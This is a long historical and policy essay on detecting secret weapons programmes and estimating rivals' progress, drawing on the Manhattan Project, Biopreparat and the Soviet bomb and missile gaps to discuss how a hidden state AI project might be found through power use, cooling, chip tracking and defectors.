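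Groves had tried to prevent this by dividing the project into compartments, so that people learned only what their own job required. At Oak Ridge, young women sat at control panels and kept needles within a marked range without knowing that they were separating uranium. A spy among them could have reported a huge, secret factory, but probably not what it was for. At Los Alamos, however, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists be able to discuss problems across the whole project, and held regular meetings where they could. As a result, many scientists there knew the design of the bomb and understood it well enough to explain it to someone else.

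In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article called "Forbidden City" about the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Document list* records it as a major leak, and a German agent could have read it by buying the newspaper.

Germany and Japan nevertheless seem to have missed the project. Their embassies in the United States had closed in December 1941, and many of the scientists at Los Alamos were refugees from Hitler or his allies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was an American ally with consulates and trade offices in the country, and Fuchs and Hall came to it because they sympathized with it. German physicists also had reason to overlook clues because they had decided that nobody could build a bomb in time. After the war Britain held ten of them in a country house with hidden microphones, which recorded their shock at the news of Hiroshima. Their reaction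 is good evidence of what those ten men believed, but not of what German intelligence as a whole knew. Wellerstein found very little published research on what the Axis powers knew, so it is hard to say how far secrecy explains their failure to find the project.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. The following year Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and other medical products. It did make some of these, but its institutes also worked on weapons, including antibiotic-resistant strains of plague, and a plant in Kazakhstan could produce anthrax by the ton. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, put its staff at more than 30,000 in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999).

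By the mid-1970s American analysts had picked out several suspicious Soviet sites in satellite photographs. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but some prominent scientists, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat story plausible. Meselson and his colleagues could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 they published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

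Even if analysts had read Sverdlovsk correctly in 1979, they would not have discovered Biopreparat, because the laboratory there belonged to the army. It took a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, to expose the network. Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he approached the British and described the network, its civilian cover and much of its research. Britain and the United States then put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts denied making weapons, but the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain in any other way, including chambers for testing germs in aerosols. Alibek defected in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

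Biopreparat stayed hidden for 16 years largely because germ weapons require little unusual equipment or expertise. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and microbiologists have many reasons to work in a pharmaceutical institute. Foreign analysts could photograph the buildings, but the photographs did not show what the staff were making. An atomic programme is harder to disguise, because few other activities need hundreds of tons of uranium ore.

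### What would give away a secret AI project

A large programme leaves traces in the materials it buys, the power it uses, the buildings it occupies and the people it recruits. Sometimes its researchers also suddenly stop publishing. Building underground hides only some of these signs. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes one source's account to the CIA of a secret underground plutonium plant in Siberia. According to the source, eight watchtowers guarded the perimeter, tremendous heat rose from the lift shaft all day, and workers came to the canteen dripping with sweat.

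Nearly all the electricity an AI data centre's chips use becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. This equipment is a key reason outsiders can find the largest sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI from public sources. Epoch AI also found that the sites it follows take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power capacity, which gives satellites plenty of time to photograph them.

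The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips. It puts the site at 170 megawatts (MW) and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a common unit, so a chip with twice its peak speed counts as two. The site's estimated power works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly double what an actual H100 system needs. A secret Chinese project using similar chips would need about twice the power and cooling to do the same work as one using H100s.

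Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU* that the size of a secret programme greatly affects whether it can be detected. They asked at what size each method of detection would stop working.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer would see | If nobody is hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very hard to find | Very hard to find |
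| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Hard to find | Very hard to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a rather small building | Mostly detectable | Could escape notice |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A major industrial site | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |

The 10 MW detection limit comes from one public study, in which a computer program sorted satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images than the public, so the true limit may be lower. An owner can also raise the limit by concealing the data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding places for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The machines could be put under the sea, but repairs would be extremely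 difficult. Using a mine is easier, and the easiest option is to disguise the data centre as an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and shift workers attract no attention.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Photographs had the same weakness with Biopreparat.

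Analysts can search for a secret programme by looking for sites that draw a large and nearly constant electrical load day and night, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do that too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that researchers in the United States have also found data centres through permits for gas turbines, but a government that wanted secrecy would not publish the permits.

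More detailed measurements can show what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether an operator could disguise this rhythm. Its detection test uses five minutes of data at a time and wrongly flags 1 percent of periods with no training. When the operator varied the work to blur the rhythm, the test still detected slow-cycling training runs in almost every period, but detected the fastest ones in only 8 to 20 percent. Even the fastest runs could still be noticed over a full day of 288 periods, because a site with no training would set off about three alarms and a site at the 8 percent rate about 23. Most of the other disguises did not work, and those that helped made training slower or less efficient.

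The method only works if someone measures the site's power use many times a second. A treaty inspector could do that, but a foreign intelligence service would need a sensor on or very near the power supply line.

### Following chips and people

Advanced AI chips are probably the closest thing in AI to uranium ore. Very few companies can make them, so investigators can start with the manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate how many chips each country has. Other specialized parts can also reveal a site, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres.

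Efforts to track AI chips still leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since the missing chips are probably spread among many small owners. But finding where chips are is much harder than finding who bought them, and researchers had located the buildings for only about 15 percent of all chips.

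Staff movements would be another sign. A secret project would want experienced AI researchers, who are few enough that others would notice if several left their companies at once, stopped attending conferences or could no longer travel. A single travel restriction is weak evidence, though. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The reason could be secret work, or a fear that the visitors would be questioned or recruited.

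Flerov's method is weaker for AI than it was for fission. American AI companies already withhold most details of their best models for commercial reasons, so a rival can learn almost nothing from one company's silence. Silence would be more informative in China, where several leading companies still publish papers and release their models. If they all stopped within a few months, an analyst would have good reason to ask why, though the companies might just have decided to charge for their work.

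### The chance of detection

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state could probably not keep a project to build superintelligence secret, given the scale it would need. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a hidden site that stayed the size of today's largest would have only about a twelfth of the largest site's capacity in three years.

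History gives less support to the argument that large projects are hard to hide, because Germany missed the Manhattan Project despite its enormous size. But Germany had no satellites, so a better objection is that future projects may not need such large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect improved algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous abilities, and new training methods to let developers spread the work over many small sites. Either change would make a project harder to detect by satellite.

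The most specific published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a joint US–Chinese regime to control AI chips. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its part competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, makes the same point by saying that the two countries could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

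That is a small share of a very large total, so the median would be more than 18 times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. The estimate also rests on judgement, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. Hiding chips should be easier today than the figures imply, because there is no agreement and there are no inspectors.

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The agency has inspectors and decades of records to help it meet that target. None of these studies of AI gives a comparable figure for the chance that an intelligence service, working from outside, would find a secret project.

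### A breakthrough inside a known company

The easiest place for a state to conceal a breakthrough is a company whose data centres are already known, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a secret model the next. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without records of who the customers are.

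Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released, but they can sometimes learn about it in other ways. The model can have visible effects, such as a sudden run of repairs to old software flaws, and its developer may describe it in public. Anthropic did so with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had not opened to the public. Lohn (2026) therefore slightly overstated the difficulty in telling the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. A government that wanted to keep such a model secret would try to avoid both visible effects and public descriptions.

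Some officials respond by assuming the worst. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission, said in 2025 that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). This may be a sensible precaution in planning, but it is the same kind of reasoning as Compton's in 1942. The assumption provides no evidence of whether the better model exists, and an analyst who adopts it can never find evidence against it.

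Better evidence would probably have to come from a person. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's professional journal, argues that human sources will matter more as AI makes technical spying cheap and fills the world with false information. The journal's readers have an obvious stake in that conclusion, but the case for it is strong when the secret is an AI model on a company's own computers, because hundreds of employees might know what the model can do.

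Even when many people know about a secret programme, it may be a long time before one of them reports it. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites, and argues that its owner could never be sure that none of the technicians would report it. MIRI favours a treaty that would reward and protect those who did. Without such a treaty, the wait could be short or very long. Klaus Fuchs approached the Soviet Union within months of joining the British atomic project. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of people for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected while in Paris.

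## Estimating when a rival will succeed

After the war, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project. Stalin obviously wanted a bomb, and by 1946 British and American agents were following the German scientists who had gone east to help build one. The hard question was when the project would succeed. In Washington, the job of answering it fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical office of the CIA and of its short-lived predecessor. Many of its nuclear specialists were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. They worked on the question for three years, but their estimate was still badly wrong when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

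### The dates they gave

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) quotes or summarizes most of the estimates. The last column compares each estimate with 29 August 1949, the date of the first Soviet bomb test.

| Date of estimate | When the first Soviet bomb would come | How late the estimate was |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 months |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest | 4 months |
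| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | 16 and 40 months |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 and 46 months |
| 23 July 1948 (Britain) | By January 1951 | 16 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 and 46 months |

The estimate of October 1946 was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons, and its drafters warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". The middle of their range was the start of 1952, 28 months after the first Soviet atomic test. Steury observes that the projections became less accurate as they became more precise. By July 1948 the analysts had named a single most probable date, 46 months after the test.

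None of the estimates treated a Soviet test in 1949 as a real possibility. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, described even mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". According to Northrup and Rock's once-secret account of how the United States detected the test, one agency's intelligence director had complained that the December 1947 estimate was so optimistic it would lull its readers into a false sense of security. He was right about the estimate, but his reason was a poor one, because a reassuring forecast can still be correct.

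The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb ten months before the earliest date in the CIA's final estimate, made in 1949, and three years and ten months before the most probable date, mid-1953. Descriptions of the error vary widely. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that he had been wrong by only a few months. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate, including the mid-1953 date. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the error at nearly three years, which matches neither date.

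### An American timetable for a Soviet bomb

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. They relied instead on the American experience, which they knew best.

The analysts' report of June 1947 shows the method most clearly. They believed the Soviet Union had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run on 2 December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb about 31½ months later, on 16 July 1945. Adding 31½ months to 1 June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

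The Soviet pilot reactor started on 25 December 1946. If the Soviet Union had then taken as long as the United States did to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, it would have tested a bomb on 8 August 1949, three weeks before it actually did. The timetable was very accurate, but the analysts had the wrong starting date. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts on the case, writes that he and his colleagues generally felt the reactor had started in mid to late 1947, and he calls this belief crucial to their earliest date for a Soviet bomb. A start at the end of 1947 would put the bomb in mid-1950, the earliest date they gave from 1948 onwards.

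Steury puts more of the blame on the timetable. He argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviet Union could draw on captured German scientists, published American reports and stolen secrets, and already knew that a bomb would work. These objections are sound, and the close fit may be partly luck, since the Soviet advantages and handicaps may have cancelled out. Soviet physicists had help that the Americans had lacked, including the design that Fuchs and Hall passed on, but they also had poor ore and a country wrecked by war.

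Steury notes that the analysts saw no Soviet advantage from spying on the Manhattan Project, and that the CIA held this view until at least July 1950, months after Fuchs was arrested. Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

They also misjudged when the Soviet effort began. They thought Moscow had no coordinated plan in August 1945 and decided only around January 1946 to use the factories of the occupied countries. According to the Nuclear Museum, the programme had begun in February 1943, though with only about twenty physicists, and it sped up in 1945. Some of the evidence for an early start was in print. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later RAND Corporation study in which researchers read Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and found the physics as advanced as any other country's. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in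 1940.

### Why they expected a long delay

At the American pace from late 1947, the Soviet Union would have had an atomic bomb in 1950. To arrive at 1953, the analysts had to believe that obstacles, mainly a shortage of uranium and Western export controls, would delay it by another three years.

The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's known high-grade uranium ore, which Steury defines as at least half uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. In June 1947, the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

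An estimate of uranium reserves depends on how low a grade of ore people are willing to mine. Producing a ton of uranium takes two tons of ore at a grade of 50 percent and a thousand tons at 0.1 percent. A Western company would probably have left the 0.1 percent ore in the ground, but Soviet officials had it dug up and sorted by hand. In July 1949 a State Department note put the whole Soviet supply up to 1957 at about 2,500 tons, and its writer expected the mines of Saxony, in East Germany, to run out within a year. But in 1954 the CIA estimated that East Germany alone had yielded between 10,000 and 15,000 tons of uranium metal by the end of 1953, and that most of the ore from the satellite countries contained less than 0.3 percent uranium oxide.

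Even if the reserve figure had been right, a shortage of ore could have limited the size of a Soviet arsenal but could hardly have delayed the first bomb by years. According to Lowenhaupt, analysts assumed that each ton of uranium in a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. A bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki contains about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so it takes 15 to 30 tons of uranium. The 514 tons of oxide in hand contained about 435 tons of uranium, enough for at least 14 bombs.

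The analysts partly recognized this. When their consultants raised the estimate of Soviet reserves in 1948, the analysts raised the number of bombs they thought the Soviet Union could have by 1955, but did not change their dates for the first bomb. The new estimate was at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950.

The case for export controls was no stronger. From April 1946 the United States restricted sales of equipment that might help process uranium, and it blocked an order for vacuum pumps from Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Steury describes a March 1948 report that assumed such controls were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. But Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that Soviet buyers at Amtorg still obtained about $3 million worth of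 goods, apparently for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a whole plant to extract radium from uranium waste. He also thought the controls had pushed Soviet and East European factories to make more of the equipment themselves, and he could not say how much they had slowed the bomb, if at all.

The one direct sign of trouble the analysts had heard of was that slow progress was worrying the "highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947. This may well have been true, but a dictator's impatience is a poor measure of progress, and by then the pilot reactor had been running for half a year.

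### Thirty tons of calcium a month

Much better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 one of its engineers went to the Americans in Berlin and told them the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. The wartime German atomic project had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had done that work, was now in Soviet service. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month and that the plant had to distil the calcium to make it pure enough.

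Reactor uranium must be very pure because even traces of boron or cadmium absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of either.

Lowenhaupt and his colleagues looked hard for an innocent explanation. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses, and the Soviet order was about a hundred times as large. Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month for radio tubes during the war, but that calcium was only 95 percent pure. A source inside the plant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium that had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, the town east of Moscow where Riehl's group was making uranium metal. By the end of the year, an American laboratory had tested samples and found them good enough for a reactor. This was an unusually strong warning sign, because almost nobody without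 an atomic programme would want so much calcium of such high purity.

The quantity of calcium also indicated the programme's scale. It takes two atoms of calcium to free one atom of uranium, which is about six times as heavy as a calcium atom, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory yield nearly 90 tons of uranium. Some calcium always goes to waste, and the analysts estimated output at up to 60 tons of uranium a month, or 720 tons a year. At that rate the 2,200 tons of reserves would last about three years.

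The Soviet Union therefore seemed to be preparing to process far more uranium than it could keep supplying. In their June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from the calcium that Moscow was building two large reactors to make plutonium. But they also wrote that the known reserves could not support a project of that size, and that the best information indicated the programme was "not proceeding well". They treated the contradiction as a reason to doubt the programme, but it was at least as good a reason to doubt their estimate of the ore reserves.

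Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained in science trusted a geological survey because it looked like hard data, and were less used to relying on secret sources. He also thinks the office may have paid too little attention to atomic energy. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with that subject. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the ore figures most directly, complaining a month after the test that they rested entirely on reasoning from pre-war geology.

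Steury's explanation is convincing, but the calcium figures, supposedly the softer evidence, were by then better supported than the ore reserve figure. Interviews, shipping papers, laboratory tests and wartime aerial photographs all supported them. The reserve figure rested on old surveys, and the analysts knew that the Soviet government was looking for more ore. A German mining expert was prospecting for the Soviet Union near Tashkent. His search apparently failed, but Soviet miners had already found usable ore in the Urals.

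The two figures still did not match in mid-1949. Bitterfeld had produced enough distilled calcium for about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most.

The Bitterfeld papers also held a clue to the timing, which the analysts noticed but misread. In November 1946 Soviet officials sent the plant purity standards based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realized that the standards had changed because the pilot reactor had started in between, on Christmas Day. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to experiments with a partial model of a reactor. That seemed reasonable, but it made their estimated dates about six months too late.

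### How mirror imaging distorted the evidence

The American timetable turned out to be a fair guide to how long the work would take. Mirror imaging caused worse errors when analysts interpreted individual facts about the Soviets by assuming they shared American habits.

A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water, and a graphite reactor needs purer uranium than a heavy-water one. Soviet purity standards for calcium were strict enough for a graphite reactor, which should have led analysts to expect that the first large Soviet reactor would use graphite. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody drew this conclusion. He supposed this was because the United States used the same pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, and the analysts thought the Soviet Union might do so too.

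By July 1949 they had proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water but had not heard even a rumour of suitable graphite. The State Department note concluded that if the Soviet Union relied on heavy water alone, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Its writer added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor, and the reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite.

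The same note mentions evidence that the Soviet Union had finished a chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. This was alarming because extraction comes late in the process, after a reactor has made the plutonium. But the United States had built its own extraction plant during the war before it had any plutonium to extract, and the State Department official suggested that the Soviet Union might have done the same. This comparison helped to explain away the evidence eight weeks before the Soviet test.

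These officials thought they were being cautious. According to the note, military planners used the estimates, so the analysts assumed that Soviet scientists would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

### How the United States detected the test

Fortunately, Washington had more than the estimates to rely on. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor" and pressed for a way to detect foreign tests. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Army Air Forces. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were routinely carrying filter papers over the North Pacific, where the prevailing winds would bring debris from a Soviet explosion. The programme was always short of money. Northrup and Rock recount that officials cut its initial request from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million.

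On 3 September 1949 one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska. Its crew exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet, and on the ground a Geiger counter registered 85 counts a minute. A second paper from the same plane registered 153. The alarm level was 50, but until 1 August it had been 100, so five weeks earlier only the second reading would have raised an alarm. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes such as earthquakes had accounted for the previous 111.

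Technicians in Alaska kept measuring the paper, and staff in Washington plotted how fast its radioactivity faded. Each radioactive substance decays at its own rate, and the readings increasingly pointed to fresh products of nuclear fission. The staff still found it hard to believe that the source was a bomb. A chart on the wall from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a first Soviet test.

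The Air Force then sent out more planes. By 16 September they had flown 92 special missions, as far as the North Pole and the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. British aircraft gathered more samples, and the Navy found debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington.

Tracerlab, a private company working for the Air Force, and the laboratory at Los Alamos analysed the samples separately. Chemists can date an explosion by how much its short-lived products have decayed. For example, if a substance with a half-life of three days has fallen to an eighth of its original amount, nine days have passed. The results pointed to an explosion in the last days of August. The debris came from a plutonium bomb with uranium around its core, and meteorologists traced the air back to Soviet territory.

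Hillenkoetter had sent Truman a cautious first report on 9 September. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* lists possible causes besides a bomb, including gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford and an accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and notes that a volcano had been active in northern Japan. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war, reviewed the evidence and agreed with the Air Force that the cause was a bomb.

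Other parts of the government had not caught up. On 16 September, while the samples were still in the laboratories, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to further spending on the detection programme, and its chairman reversed the order only after persuasion. On 20 September the Office of Reports and Estimates produced a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr attributes this to the office's analysts having little contact with scientific intelligence.

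Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. His aides had considered waiting a few days for fuller analysis, but a caller warned them that a rumour was about to reach the public. In *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (Truman, 1949), he said he was releasing the news because Americans were entitled to know as much as national security allowed, but he did not explain how he knew about the test. The announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had meant to keep the test secret, partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

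Detection greatly reduced the harm from the bad estimate. Without detection, Washington might have kept planning for years as though only the United States had atomic bombs, and American rearmament might have started later.

### A procedure for dating a rival's success

The analysts of the 1940s had most of the evidence for a better estimate, but they lacked a method to keep one confident assumption from outweighing everything else. The following procedure draws on their mistakes, and the figures show how it might have worked in 1947.

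1. **Estimate from the inputs.** Work out how soon the rival could have enough of each necessary material for one device, and keep this apart from how many it could eventually build. Analysts allowed about 200 tons of uranium for the first loading of large reactors. Bitterfeld's calcium could supply that much metal in less than four months at full output, and the Soviet Union already had enough oxide. Uranium was therefore unlikely to delay the first bomb by years.
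2. **Estimate from the rival's own path.** List what the rival has already finished, when it started and what outside help it has. One's own history can suggest how long the next stage will take, but the starting date should be a range. If the pilot reactor could have started at any time between December 1946 and December 1947, an American pace leads to a bomb between August 1949 and the middle of 1950.
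3. **Compare the results and investigate any disagreement.** Different people should make the separate estimates, so that nobody adjusts one to fit the other. When the results conflict, the analysts should ask which assumption has had the least testing.
4. **Give an earliest date and a likeliest date, with a probability for each.** The earliest date should combine the earliest plausible start with the fastest plausible pace. The likeliest should include only those delays for which there is some evidence.

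A rough calculation shows how much the third step could have mattered. Suppose the analysts had been 70 percent sure that their estimate of Soviet ore was about right. Suppose also that there was a 10 percent chance Moscow would order so much calcium if the estimate was right, and a 60 percent chance if it was far too low. The order should then have cut their confidence in the estimate to 28 percent. These inputs are guesses, but to justify keeping the estimate, the analysts would have had to be nearly certain of it beforehand or treat the calcium order as almost worthless evidence.

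On this reasoning, a fair estimate in 1947 might have put the earliest date in the second half of 1949 and the most likely date in 1950 or 1951. That is easier to say in hindsight, because nobody in Washington knew about the reactor that had started at Christmas, and the change in purity standards was an ambiguous clue. But an analyst who admitted that the start date was uncertain would have had no grounds for calling January 1950 the earliest possible date.

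Analysts should also say in advance what evidence would change their estimated dates. In July 1949, a finished extraction plant should have led analysts to bring the earliest date forward, or at least to explain in the estimate why they had not.

An "earliest" date is as vague as the word "may" unless it comes with a probability. If an air defence system takes three years to build, a government that starts three years before its rival's most likely date of success has about an even chance of finishing too late. Stated probabilities would also have made it harder for Hillenkoetter to choose, after the test, which date Congress should judge him by.

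## Checking an alarm for exaggeration

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In the following decade, they twice made the opposite mistake, crediting the Soviet Union with bombers, and later missiles, that it had not built.

### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union showed a new jet bomber, the M-4, at the Moscow May Day parade of 1954. NATO called it the Bison, and it seemed to be nearly a match for the American B-52. At an air display in 1955 ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, what were apparently the same ten then came past again in a different formation, and observers counted at least 20. An air force can rarely fly all its aircraft on one day, so analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might own as many as 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. (The details of the trick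 are uncertain. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons, has ten bombers of two types passing six times.)

This kind of error grows when analysts turn a count into a production rate. For example, a factory that builds 40 aircraft a year will have built 160 after four years, while one that builds ten a year will have built 40.

The forecasts also depended on a belief about Soviet plans. In a March 1956 estimate reprinted in the CIA volume, the agencies wrote that Soviet leaders would have to rely mainly on aircraft for long-range attack through 1959, and would therefore put a substantial effort into bombers. They added that Moscow might prefer to concentrate on missiles, which it did.

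U-2 spy planes began to correct the error that summer. The Air Force was claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. They photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. It would have been odd for all nine bases to be empty of Bisons if the Soviet Union had 100 of them, though this did not prove that the factory was idle. Official estimates still stayed too high until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

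### What Sputnik proved

Sputnik surprised the public much more than it surprised American intelligence agencies. In March 1957 the agencies had written that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year and would probably try hard to be first, as Amy Ryan and Gary Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's professional journal.

The Soviet satellite launched on 4 October 1957 weighed 84 kilograms, and a second one launched in November weighed about half a tonne. A rocket that can put such loads into orbit can also send a heavy warhead from one continent to another, so the launches were good evidence of what Soviet engines could lift. They gave no evidence of the rocket's accuracy, or of whether a warhead would survive its fall through the atmosphere. In the Soviet missile test that August, the dummy warhead had broken up. The launches also didn't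 show that factories were making the rocket in quantity or that soldiers could fire it at short notice.

In December 1957, US intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, reviewed the episode in a 1968 paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He called this the greatest overestimate of the period and thought the impression Sputnik had made was one of the causes.

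Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted that production had begun, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the affair (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

### The missile gap

From early 1960 the agencies forecast the number of launchers, since a missile is little use without one. The CIA has declassified most of the estimates, and the table compares the forecasts in them with the actual numbers from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

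| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1961 (majority: September) | 10–25 | – | About 50 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | – | 640 | 91 |
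| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | – | About 250 | 91 |

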